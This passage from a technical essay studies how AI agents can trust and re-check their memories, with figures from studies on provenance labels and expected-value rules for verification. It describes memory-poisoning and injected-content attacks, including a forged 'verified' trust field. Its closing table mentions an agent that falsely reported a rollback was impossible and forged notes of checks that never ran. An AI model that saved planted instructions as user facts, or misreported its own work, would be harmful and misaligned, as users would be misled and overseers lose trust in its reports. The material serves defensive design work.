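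Ouyang and Hou compared signatures alone with signatures plus labels that pass from each entry to the entries derived from it. Signatures alone stopped only one of three attacks, the one in which an unknown writer added entries. They failed against the other two, in which the agent itself saved the attacker's text or a summary of it. Adding the labels stopped all three attacks and took well under a millisecond extra for each read or write. These tests used scripted agents, so they show that the rules work as designed but not how often the attacks succeed against real models. In a small test with GPT-5.3-Codex, the agent took the unwanted action in 5 of 20 runs without a defence and in none with the labels.

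The labels have to come from the harness. In Karamchandani and colleagues' attack, the forger simply wrote "verified" in the trust field.

### How labels get lost

Most memory systems condense and merge entries, which tends to remove labels. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, give the example of a web page containing an instruction to resume a certain workflow in future. The summariser may save this as "user workflow memory", and the agent later treats the page's instruction as the user's habit. When the summariser had no instruction to track sources, this happened to at least 95.8 per cent of the planted texts in one set of tests.

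A stored memory can lose the speaker's doubt in the same way. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found that two memory products turned a casual, hedged remark that someone was an admin into a confident, dated statement of fact. Each of the four models tested as summarisers dropped the doubt in at least four of five phrasings.

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested seven ways of writing memories with seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some claims from other sources ended up looking like the user's own facts or decisions. The remaining combination avoided this only by saving none of the claims. Overall, the systems saved 26 per cent of the claims, and gave about two-thirds of those they saved (17.8 per cent of all the claims) more authority than their source justified.

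When the researchers forced the summariser to save the claims, telling it to keep their source reduced the share it upgraded from 55.8 per cent to 9.9 per cent. In a full test from conversation to action, automatically assigned labels reduced the rate of unauthorised actions from 16.9 per cent to zero. The agent completed about 40 per cent of legitimate tasks with or without the labels.

Ordinary programming errors also destroy labels. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a merging step that rebuilt each entry's metadata from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped the rest, including one that another team relied on. The developers added an automated test that fails if merging loses this information. In *From Lossy to Verified* (2026), a merged entry keeps the source references of both originals.

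Deciding how much each source contributed is harder. Ouyang and Hou's system can use a model to score, from 0 to 1, how much each earlier entry influenced a new one, and it ignores scores at or below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.3, and the score is 0.9 for the first summary and falls by 30 per cent with each further one. By the fifth summary it is 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or 0.22, so the label disappears and the system treats the entry as trusted. An attacker can also lower the score by surrounding the false claim with true material. A stricter setting blocks sensitive actions based on any memory without a recorded source, but it also blocks some legitimate reminders.

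### The cost of keeping labels

*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) measured the effects of labels in a simulated office over 60 sessions. The agent received payment accounts and contact details, some from the user and some from outside documents. Six models were each tested on 150 planted items. In one condition, the model could see the labels but could also ignore them. In another, the harness also enforced the labels by asking the user before any payment or message that relied on an outside detail. The table shows the percentage of planted items that led to a wrong action.

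| Model | No labels | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93 | 67 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Most of the models respected a visible label, but a developer can't assume that the next model will. The remaining 5 per cent for Llama came from a simulated user who approved one bad request in ten. When the user approved half of the bad requests, the figure rose to 15 per cent. The planted texts were simple and didn't adapt to the defence, so a determined attacker might succeed more often than the first two columns show.

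With no attacker present and no enforcement, the agent correctly completed between 89 and 100 per cent of requests without involving the user. Enforcement reduced this to 86 per cent for every model. The figure is the same for all of them because each run had 105 requests that depended on a known detail, and 15 of the details came from outside. Each of these required one exchange with the user, after which the harness stored the answer as the user's own statement. The number of added exchanges therefore depends on how many outside facts the agent uses, not on how often it uses them. These results assume that the user always knows the right answer, but a real user might read the false account number back from the same email.

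Showing labels without enforcing them had a larger downside for the careful models. Gemini completed only 70 per cent of requests without asking the user a question. The software could merge the user's answer with an outside entry on the same subject and give the result the lower of the two trust levels. The agent then treated the user's answer as untrusted and asked again. Of Gemini's 155 questions, 80 concerned details that the user had already supplied. Under enforcement, the harness kept trusted and untrusted entries apart, which stopped the repeated questions.

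Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by labelling each claim instead of the whole entry. If a merged note contains a payment schedule from the user and an account number from an email, the schedule stays trusted and only the account number needs confirmation.

Labels also help after someone discovers an attack. Motwani withdrew every document that carried a planted item. Without labels, 67 to 93 per cent of the saved items stayed in memory, because nothing linked them to their source. With labels, the harness removed all of these items. But these labels covered everything the agent noted after reading an outside document in the same session, so withdrawing a document would also remove genuine facts recorded alongside the false ones.

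## When a fresh look is worth its cost

Enforced labels stopped almost every planted detail in Motwani's simulation, but the user had to answer a question about each detail that came from outside. An agent can read a bank ledger without interrupting anyone, but this still takes time and tokens. An agent that checked every record before every step would get little done, so agents need a way to choose which checks to make.

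### Weighing a look against a loss

Suppose the bill-paying agent has a supplier's account number in its notes and is about to send $500 to it. Whether it should check the number first depends on four quantities:

- *p*, the probability that the record is wrong
- *d*, the probability that a look reveals the error if there is one
- *L*, the loss from acting on the wrong record
- *c*, the cost of looking

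If the agent doesn't look, its expected loss is pL. If it looks, it pays *c* and still suffers the loss when the record is wrong and the look misses the error, which adds p(1 − d)L. Looking is therefore cheaper when c + p(1 − d)L < pL, or more simply when

p × d × L > c

If the number has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong and a check catches nine errors in ten, checking saves an average of $4.50 on a $500 payment, so it is worth doing if it costs $1. On a $5 payment the same check saves an average of 4.5 cents, so the agent should go ahead without it.

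This is a simple case of the value of information, which is usually measured as the money a person can expect to gain by learning something before choosing. Decision theorists usually credit the idea to Ronald Howard's 1966 work on information value theory, but *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites an earlier work, by Schlaifer in 1959, for this measure. The gain comes from being able to choose differently, so checking the ledger saves nothing if the agent would send the $500 whatever it showed.

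A check is useful only if the software would do something else after bad news. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a designer can easily miss this by scoring each check by how much it should reduce the risk of the planned payment. Good news lowers that risk and bad news raises it, and on average the two cancel exactly, so software that used this score would never check anything.

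The rule also needs a term for false alarms. Let *f* be the probability that a look suggests an error when the record is right, and *W* the cost of the agent's response. The agent should look when

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × W

Suppose an agent has just paid a $500 invoice and estimates a 10% chance that the payment failed, which would mean a $50 late fee. It can check the bank's page, but for the first minute the page omits a genuine payment one time in five. If the agent sends another $500, which it can't get back, whenever the page shows no payment, checking during that minute saves $5 on average in late fees but loses $90 on average in double payments. Once the page has had time to refresh, it no longer omits genuine payments, and checking is worth up to $5.

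Even an accurate checker can do more harm than good. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* tested a model that monitored agents and intervened when it predicted they would fail. The model scored 0.94 at telling failing runs from successful ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Yet because its interventions disrupted runs that would have succeeded, they lowered one agent model's success rate by 26 percentage points and hardly affected another's. The paper recommends a trial on 50 tasks before turning on such a checker.

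### How old a record may be

To use the rule, the agent needs an estimate of *p*. If changes happen at random at a constant average rate *r*, the probability that a record has gone stale after time *t* is

p = 1 − e^(−rt)

Putting this into the basic rule gives a maximum age for the record:

t = −ln(1 − c / (d × L)) / r

Suppose that the account details change about once every 50 hours (a rate of 0.02 per hour), that a look costs $1, and that *d* is 0.9. For a payment with a $500 loss at stake, a look is worth its cost once *p* exceeds 1/450, or 0.22 per cent, which happens after about 6.7 minutes. For a payment with a $5 loss at stake, the threshold is 22 per cent, which *p* reaches after about 12.6 hours, so a single expiry date for each memory entry can't be right for both payments. If the loss is below $1.11, a look is never worth its cost, however old the record is.

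The calculation assumes the record was correct when the agent wrote it. If one entry in 400 is wrong from the start, *p* is already 0.25 per cent at age zero, which is above the threshold for the $500 payment, so the agent should look every time. Reading each entry back right after writing it lowers that starting error and can save many looks later.

In *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, Cho and Garcia-Molina made the same assumption about random changes for a web crawler, a program that revisits pages to keep local copies up to date. They found that the model fitted data from 270 websites over more than four months. If a crawler visits each page at fixed intervals, the average share of copies that are up to date is (1 − e^(−q))/q, where *q* is the average number of changes between visits. With one visit per change, 63 per cent of the copies are up to date. Reaching 80 per cent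 takes slightly more than two visits per change.

Under this model, visiting every page equally often always keeps copies fresher on average than visiting each page in proportion to how often it changes, according to lecture slides from Duke University. Suppose a crawler can make ten visits a day, and one page changes nine times a day while another changes once. Proportional visits keep each copy fresh 63 per cent of the time. With five visits each, the fast page is fresh 46 per cent of the time and the slow one 91 per cent, for an average of 68.5. Also according to the slides, it isn't worth trying to keep up with pages that change too fast for the crawler's resources.

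Unlike a crawler, which must have its copies ready before anyone searches, an agent can wait until it needs a fact and then look it up. For something like a share price, it should look it up each time instead of acting on a stored record. It also has reason to treat some records differently from others, because a wrong account number does more harm than a wrong office address.

The rate of real changes varies over time. According to *An Adaptive Model for Optimizing Performance of an Incremental Web Crawler*, a large study found that most web pages change between 5 am and 5 pm, Silicon Valley time, from Monday to Friday. Suppose the account details follow that pattern with the same weekly average. The formula gives a record from 5 pm on Friday a 70 per cent chance of being stale by 5 am on Monday, although almost no changes happen in those hours. During working hours the true rate is 0.056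 per hour, and an agent making a $500 payment can rely on the record for only 2.4 minutes.

*A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) still makes the standard assumption that pages change at a constant rate, but it adds signals that a page may have changed and allows for those signals to be wrong. An agent could likewise treat a supplier's email about new bank details only as a reason to check.

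### Refusing without looking

An agent can act or look first, and Wang and colleagues add a third choice, which is to decline. In their example, a user gave the agent a shipping address sixty days ago. The agent should use the address for routine documents, but it should confirm it before shipping something valuable and decline to ship if it can't.

With invented figures, let the chance of a wrong address be 10 per cent and the cost of declining $20. A check costs $1 and gives the right answer nine times in ten, whether the address is right or wrong. Wang and colleagues' formulas then give three ranges:

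| Loss if the address is wrong | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below about $51 | Ship without checking |
| $51 to $1,540 | Check, and ship only if the check confirms the address |
| Above $1,540 | Decline without checking |

Under the basic rule, checking would be worthwhile from about $11. The threshold is higher here because the agent pays $20 whenever a check leads it to decline, even if the alarm is false. At the top of the range, a confirmed address still has a 1.2 per cent chance of being wrong, and the expected loss from that risk is nearly as large as the cost of declining. The most valuable shipments therefore need a more reliable check, such as a call to the customer. Additional ordinary checks can substitute for it only if their errors are independent.

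AMV-Guard is software that works out which remembered facts an action depends on, estimates how likely each is to be wrong, and picks checks by their expected value. Its developers tested it on 640 simulated tasks, repeated three times, in which most of the planned actions were unsafe because something had changed.

| Policy | Harmful actions let through (%) | Average cost of checks | Tasks in which an approved action went ahead (%) |
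|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 66.7 | 0 | 100 |
| Check everything | 23.7 | 1.98 | 62.7 |
| Same information as AMV-Guard, fixed choice of checks | 0 | 1.84 | 38.8 |
| AMV-Guard | 0 | 1.22 | 44.2 |

Only a third of the original actions were safe, and AMV-Guard allowed all of those, so it wasn't too cautious even though it acted in fewer than half of the tasks. The policy of checking everything still allowed many harmful actions, probably because some facts had no reliable check and the policy had no rule for declining to act.

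The results were weaker in a second environment, AppWorld, where the researchers used a simplified version. The agent completed 35.5 per cent of tasks when it never checked, 28.0 per cent with AMV-Guard and 11.0 per cent when it checked everything. AMV-Guard let through harmful actions in 7.9 per cent of cases, against 19.0 per cent without checks. Whether that added safety is worth the drop in completed tasks depends on *L*.

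Sometimes no single check is worth making on its own, but two together are. Before paying a disputed invoice, an agent may need to confirm both that the account number is correct and that the dispute has ended. Confirming only one leaves too much risk, so software that evaluates checks one at a time will make neither and decline to pay. In development tests, letting AMV-Guard plan two checks ahead raised the share of safe actions it allowed from 17 to 100 per cent.

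### Looks that reveal nothing

If *d* is zero, the left side of the rule is zero, and a look is useless even if it takes no effort. Gupta's agent gained nothing by listing the old folder, and reading a ledger can't reveal a late payment that hasn't gone out yet.

A fresh look can also fail because the model misreads what it sees. When GLM-5.1 checked notes against pictures of the frozen lake, it flagged "safe" entries about equally often whether they were true or false. When *d* and *f* are that close, the agent learns almost nothing from the check, and *p* barely changes. A designer can discover this only by testing the check on records known to be wrong.

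A second check helps only if it can fail independently of the first. Two independent checks that each catch 90 per cent of errors together miss 1 per cent, but reading the same outdated page twice may still miss 10 per cent. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) models a harder case, in which the reliability of one check changes over time without the agent knowing. Its results come from simulations without language models, so they don't show how real agents would perform.

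Telling the agent to verify may also contribute little to the benefit of a second look. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) studies agents whose tools return corrupted data, and includes a comparison in which a second run repeats the task without seeing the first answer. If that run can reach clean data, it can recover without being told to check. Showing it the first answer may focus the check, but may also bias it toward the same mistake.

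### Attackers who choose the moment

The formula for a record's maximum age assumes that changes are independent of what the agent is doing. An attacker who knows that the agent trusts an account number for 6.7 minutes after checking it can replace the number just after a check. The attacker also prefers records with a large *L*, so a supplier's long history of stable details is weak evidence that they will be unchanged on the day a large invoice is due. The decision to call the supplier before a first payment to a new account should therefore not depend on the estimated *p*.

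An opponent can also exploit the time that checking takes. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) analysed 300 runs in which agents looked for security flaws in open-source software. The agents spent 73.8 per cent of their time testing suspicions, and testing one took 11.1 times as long as forming it. The paper therefore proposes that defenders add harmless code that looks vulnerable, to use up a hostile agent's time. The same tactic would work against the bill-paying agent. Fifty emails about changed accounts would each require a phone call, and someone under pressure might start approving the changes without calling.

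### Errors with a common source

If an agent has an independent 1 per cent chance of a fatal error at each step, it completes 50 steps about 61 per cent of the time. Multiplying the steps' success rates in this way underestimates reliability when errors cluster in the same runs, because more of the other runs finish without errors. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) tested for such clustering and found a small amount in one of four conditions, where reasoning steps shared a context.

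Errors are likely to cluster much more among records that an agent copied from one document. Suppose twenty small payments all depend on the same summary, which has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, and each wrong payment would lose $20. Checking the original document before one payment saves 36 cents on average, less than the $1 the check costs. But a single check covers all twenty payments, so it saves $7.20 on average. An agent that applies the rule to each payment separately will never check. The harness can add up the possible losses before applying the rule if it tracks where each entry came from.

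Small risks also add up, even when none of them alone justifies a fresh look. *CASEL* (2026) describes an optional ledger that totals the estimated harm of every action an agent takes directly and blocks any action that would push the total over a set budget. If each small payment carries an expected loss of 50 cents and the budget is $20, the agent can make 40 payments before it must do something more careful. The paper calls this accounting rather than a guarantee, because the total is reliable only if no estimate is too low.

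### How agents behave when looking has a price

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, tested agents in a grid game where gathering extra information uses energy. The agent has to collect three keys and leave through a door, but it sees only the 5-by-5 area around it, and some of what it sees is wrong. It can use energy to scan a wider area for one step or to measure nearby squares whose contents are hidden. When its energy runs low, its moves fail more often.

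As the game goes on, hazards spread, conditions shift every 25 steps, and the agent jumps to another part of the grid every 50 steps. The researchers ran 50 games at each of three sizes. The table shows the percentage of games each model won.

| Model | 6×6 | 8×8 | 10×10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 | 28 | 38 |
| GPT-5.2 | 48 | 40 | 26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48 | 42 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34 | 22 | 30 |
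| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The four better models spent energy on looking mostly in their first few steps and then almost stopped. Their early information went stale because the world changed, so this pattern made less sense than it would in a fixed world. A rule based on the information's age would have spread the looks out. The free view of nearby squares may have partly made up for the stale information. Qwen3 hardly spent any energy on looking and used it instead on squares with unknown effects.

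GPT-5 mini bought the most information early and won in the fewest steps, but it did not win most often. The step counts cover only won games, so GPT-5 mini's wins may have come from easier grids. With 50 games per grid size, ten-point gaps between models could also be chance. The study is better evidence that agents time their looks poorly than of how much they should spend on them.

An agent that weighs costs also has to notice when they change. *CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gave models travel-planning tasks in which every tool had a price and there were several ways to reach the same result. GPT-5 found the cheapest sequence in 95.5 per cent of the shorter tasks but in fewer than 75 per cent of the hardest, and in about 35 per cent when prices changed partway through. Those tools did more than observe the environment, and newer models may do better. Still, ordinary software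 can easily multiply *p*, *d* and *L*, so the harness can do that and leave the model to judge what the action depends on.

Some researchers in reinforcement learning, where software learns from rewards by trial and error, include the cost of observation in the problem. In *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (2020), the agent chooses at each step what to do and whether to measure the result. Each measurement has a cost, *c*. If the agent doesn't measure, it relies on its own estimate, but its reward still depends on the true state, so a bad estimate lowers its later reward. *Act-Then-Measure* (2023) describes the same choice using a belief state like that of Kaelbling and colleagues' robot.

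*Dynamic Observation Policies in Observation Cost-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives each observation a flag that marks whether it comes from a fresh measurement. The flag would be easy to copy, and it would give a language model information it often lacks about the text in its context. The main assumption, that a fresh look settles the question, is harder to carry over. In *Scientific Discovery and the Cost of Measurement* (2021), for instance, the agent can always remove its uncertainty by accepting a penalty, so *d* is 1 and there are no false alarms. A payment agent also can't learn when to check by trial and error, because its errors would include paying the wrong supplier.

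### Two checks for six memories

A harness may limit the number of checks instead of attaching a penalty to each one, so the agent has to choose what to check. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six one-line memories about a business and let them open the source records behind two. According to one memory, a discount had lost customers and nobody should use it again. A newer record had withdrawn that ban, and an agent that opened the source would see it. A competitor then cut its prices, which made the discount tempting.

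In the main run, six models opened the source of the ban in 20 per cent of episodes. When the researcher replaced the ban with a neutral fact, the models opened the same source in 67 per cent. When the ban was out of date, the models still followed it in 77 per cent of decisions. An earlier study by the same researcher found that agents mostly check memories that support the plan they already have.

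Moving one of the two checks to the right record raised the number of decisions that matched the current record from 34 to 145 out of 150, and from 92 to 247 out of 250 with ten other models. The agents could evidently use the information once they had it. This shows how much the choice of checks can matter when the number of checks stays the same, but the method couldn't be deployed because it relied on the experimenter knowing which record mattered.

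A practical version also worked. In a store with three memories that stated limits, one of them stale, Nakayashiki told the agents to prefer checking memories that limit one of the available options. Correct decisions rose from 16 out of 150 to all 150. Showing the date of the latest source record made no clear difference, since a date shows that something changed but not whether the change matters to the decision. The instruction directs checks towards memories with a large *L*. It might do worse in a store where the stale memory is not a limit on the tempting option.

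A bigger budget partly solves the problem. With four checks instead of two, the agents opened the right source in 89 per cent of episodes without help. In *Safe Under Budget?*, web agents running on a small model sometimes completed tasks with unsafe side effects when they had too few chances to verify. An agent that runs out of checks should stop before an irreversible action.

For work that passes through several models, *Sherlock* (2025) prioritizes checks by how much each step can damage the final result. It always checks the last step, then the first steps, because their errors spread furthest, and then the steps that combine the most inputs. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) concentrates its safeguards on steps that change the environment. Both methods approximate *L* without a dollar estimate.

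Checking every step is a poor use of money if most steps are already right. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a coding agent solved 75.5 per cent of tasks on its own. When a verifier chose between three proposed actions at each step, the agent solved 76.2 per cent at 2.16 times the cost, and with five proposals it solved 76.0 per cent at 2.32 times the cost. The verifier compared proposed actions rather than reading the environment, but the same trade-off applies to any check that an agent repeats at every step.

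### Delay, load and hostile text

The cost *c* includes time as well as the price of tokens. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a system that uses tools to gather evidence for its verdicts, and running it during a task made the task take about ten times as long. While the agent waits, its other observations age. If it checks five facts in turn before a purchase, the first may be out of date by the time it has checked the fifth, so it should check the fastest-changing fact last.

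Fresh looks also put load on the service. An agent that refreshed a record every 6.7 minutes, instead of only before a payment, would send about 215 requests a day, and a thousand such agents would send about 215,000. The service may respond by limiting requests or serving older copies, which lowers *d* for everyone. Having the service notify agents when something changes is less work for both sides, provided the agent still looks before a large payment in case a notice went missing.

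Finally, a fresh look can bring in hostile text that the old record did not contain. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) lists email, code hosting, messaging, payment and search tools among the channels that can carry injected content to an agent. Suppose one look in 10,000 leads to an attack that costs $50,000. That adds $5 to the price of a $1 look and raises the maximum age of the record for the $500 payment from 6.7 to about 40 minutes. Making the look safer is usually better than looking less often. For example, a request that returns only an account balance leaves an attacker far less room for hostile text than a web page does.

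### The earlier cases compared

The table applies the question behind *d* to each of the main cases. Nobody reran the real incidents with a different safeguard, so the remedies for Gupta, Grigorev and Yue are the ones that fit the known facts. For the experiments, the last column lists what helped in the tests.

| Case | What failed | Would a look have revealed it? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta's files | The agent believed it had created a folder | Yes, in the new folder but not the old one | Read-back before moving anything |
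| Grigorev's database | A state file was missing, and its replacement listed the wrong objects | Yes, from creation dates or contents, but not from Terraform's refresh | Deletion protection and separate backups |
| Lemkin's rollback | The agent wrongly reported that recovery was impossible | Yes | Trying the rollback |
| Yue's inbox | An instruction disappeared, probably in compaction | Not in the inbox, but in the full log | Approval that the harness enforces |
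| Tea in *Pokémon Blue* | The notes contained a false goal | No, because each failed search fitted the belief | Telling the model to ignore what it knew of the game |
| Frozen lake | Notes were stale | Yes, if the model could read the grid | Removing stale notes in small batches, for most models |
| Leg cast and bicycle | A new fact undermined an old one without mentioning it | Only by asking the user | Reviewing related entries when the new fact arrives |
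| Bus routes | Conditions changed and later returned | Yes, over several reviews | Suspending a record and restoring it later |
| Changing web pages | The page changed while the model was thinking | Yes, just before the click | A last check, or a condition attached to the write |
| Order that the customer cancelled | The facts were current but the plan was old | Only by comparing the plan's inputs with current versions | Links from each plan to its inputs |
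| Lost acknowledgement | The reply went missing after the action | Yes, if reads are up to date | Checking before a retry, or reusing the key |
| Late commit | The action took effect after the check | No, not before the retry | The same key from the first attempt |
| Redelivery | The network delivered one request twice | Only afterwards, in the service's records | A key on every write |
| Restored checkpoint | The agent's records predated its own action | Yes, but nothing prompted a look | Holding back irreversible actions until the job is final |
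| Planted memories | The agent saved an outsider's false statement | Sometimes, through an independent source or the user | Source labels that the harness enforces |
| Forged notes of finished checks | The agent skipped a check that had never run | Yes, in a log that only the check can write to | Requiring a matching log entry |
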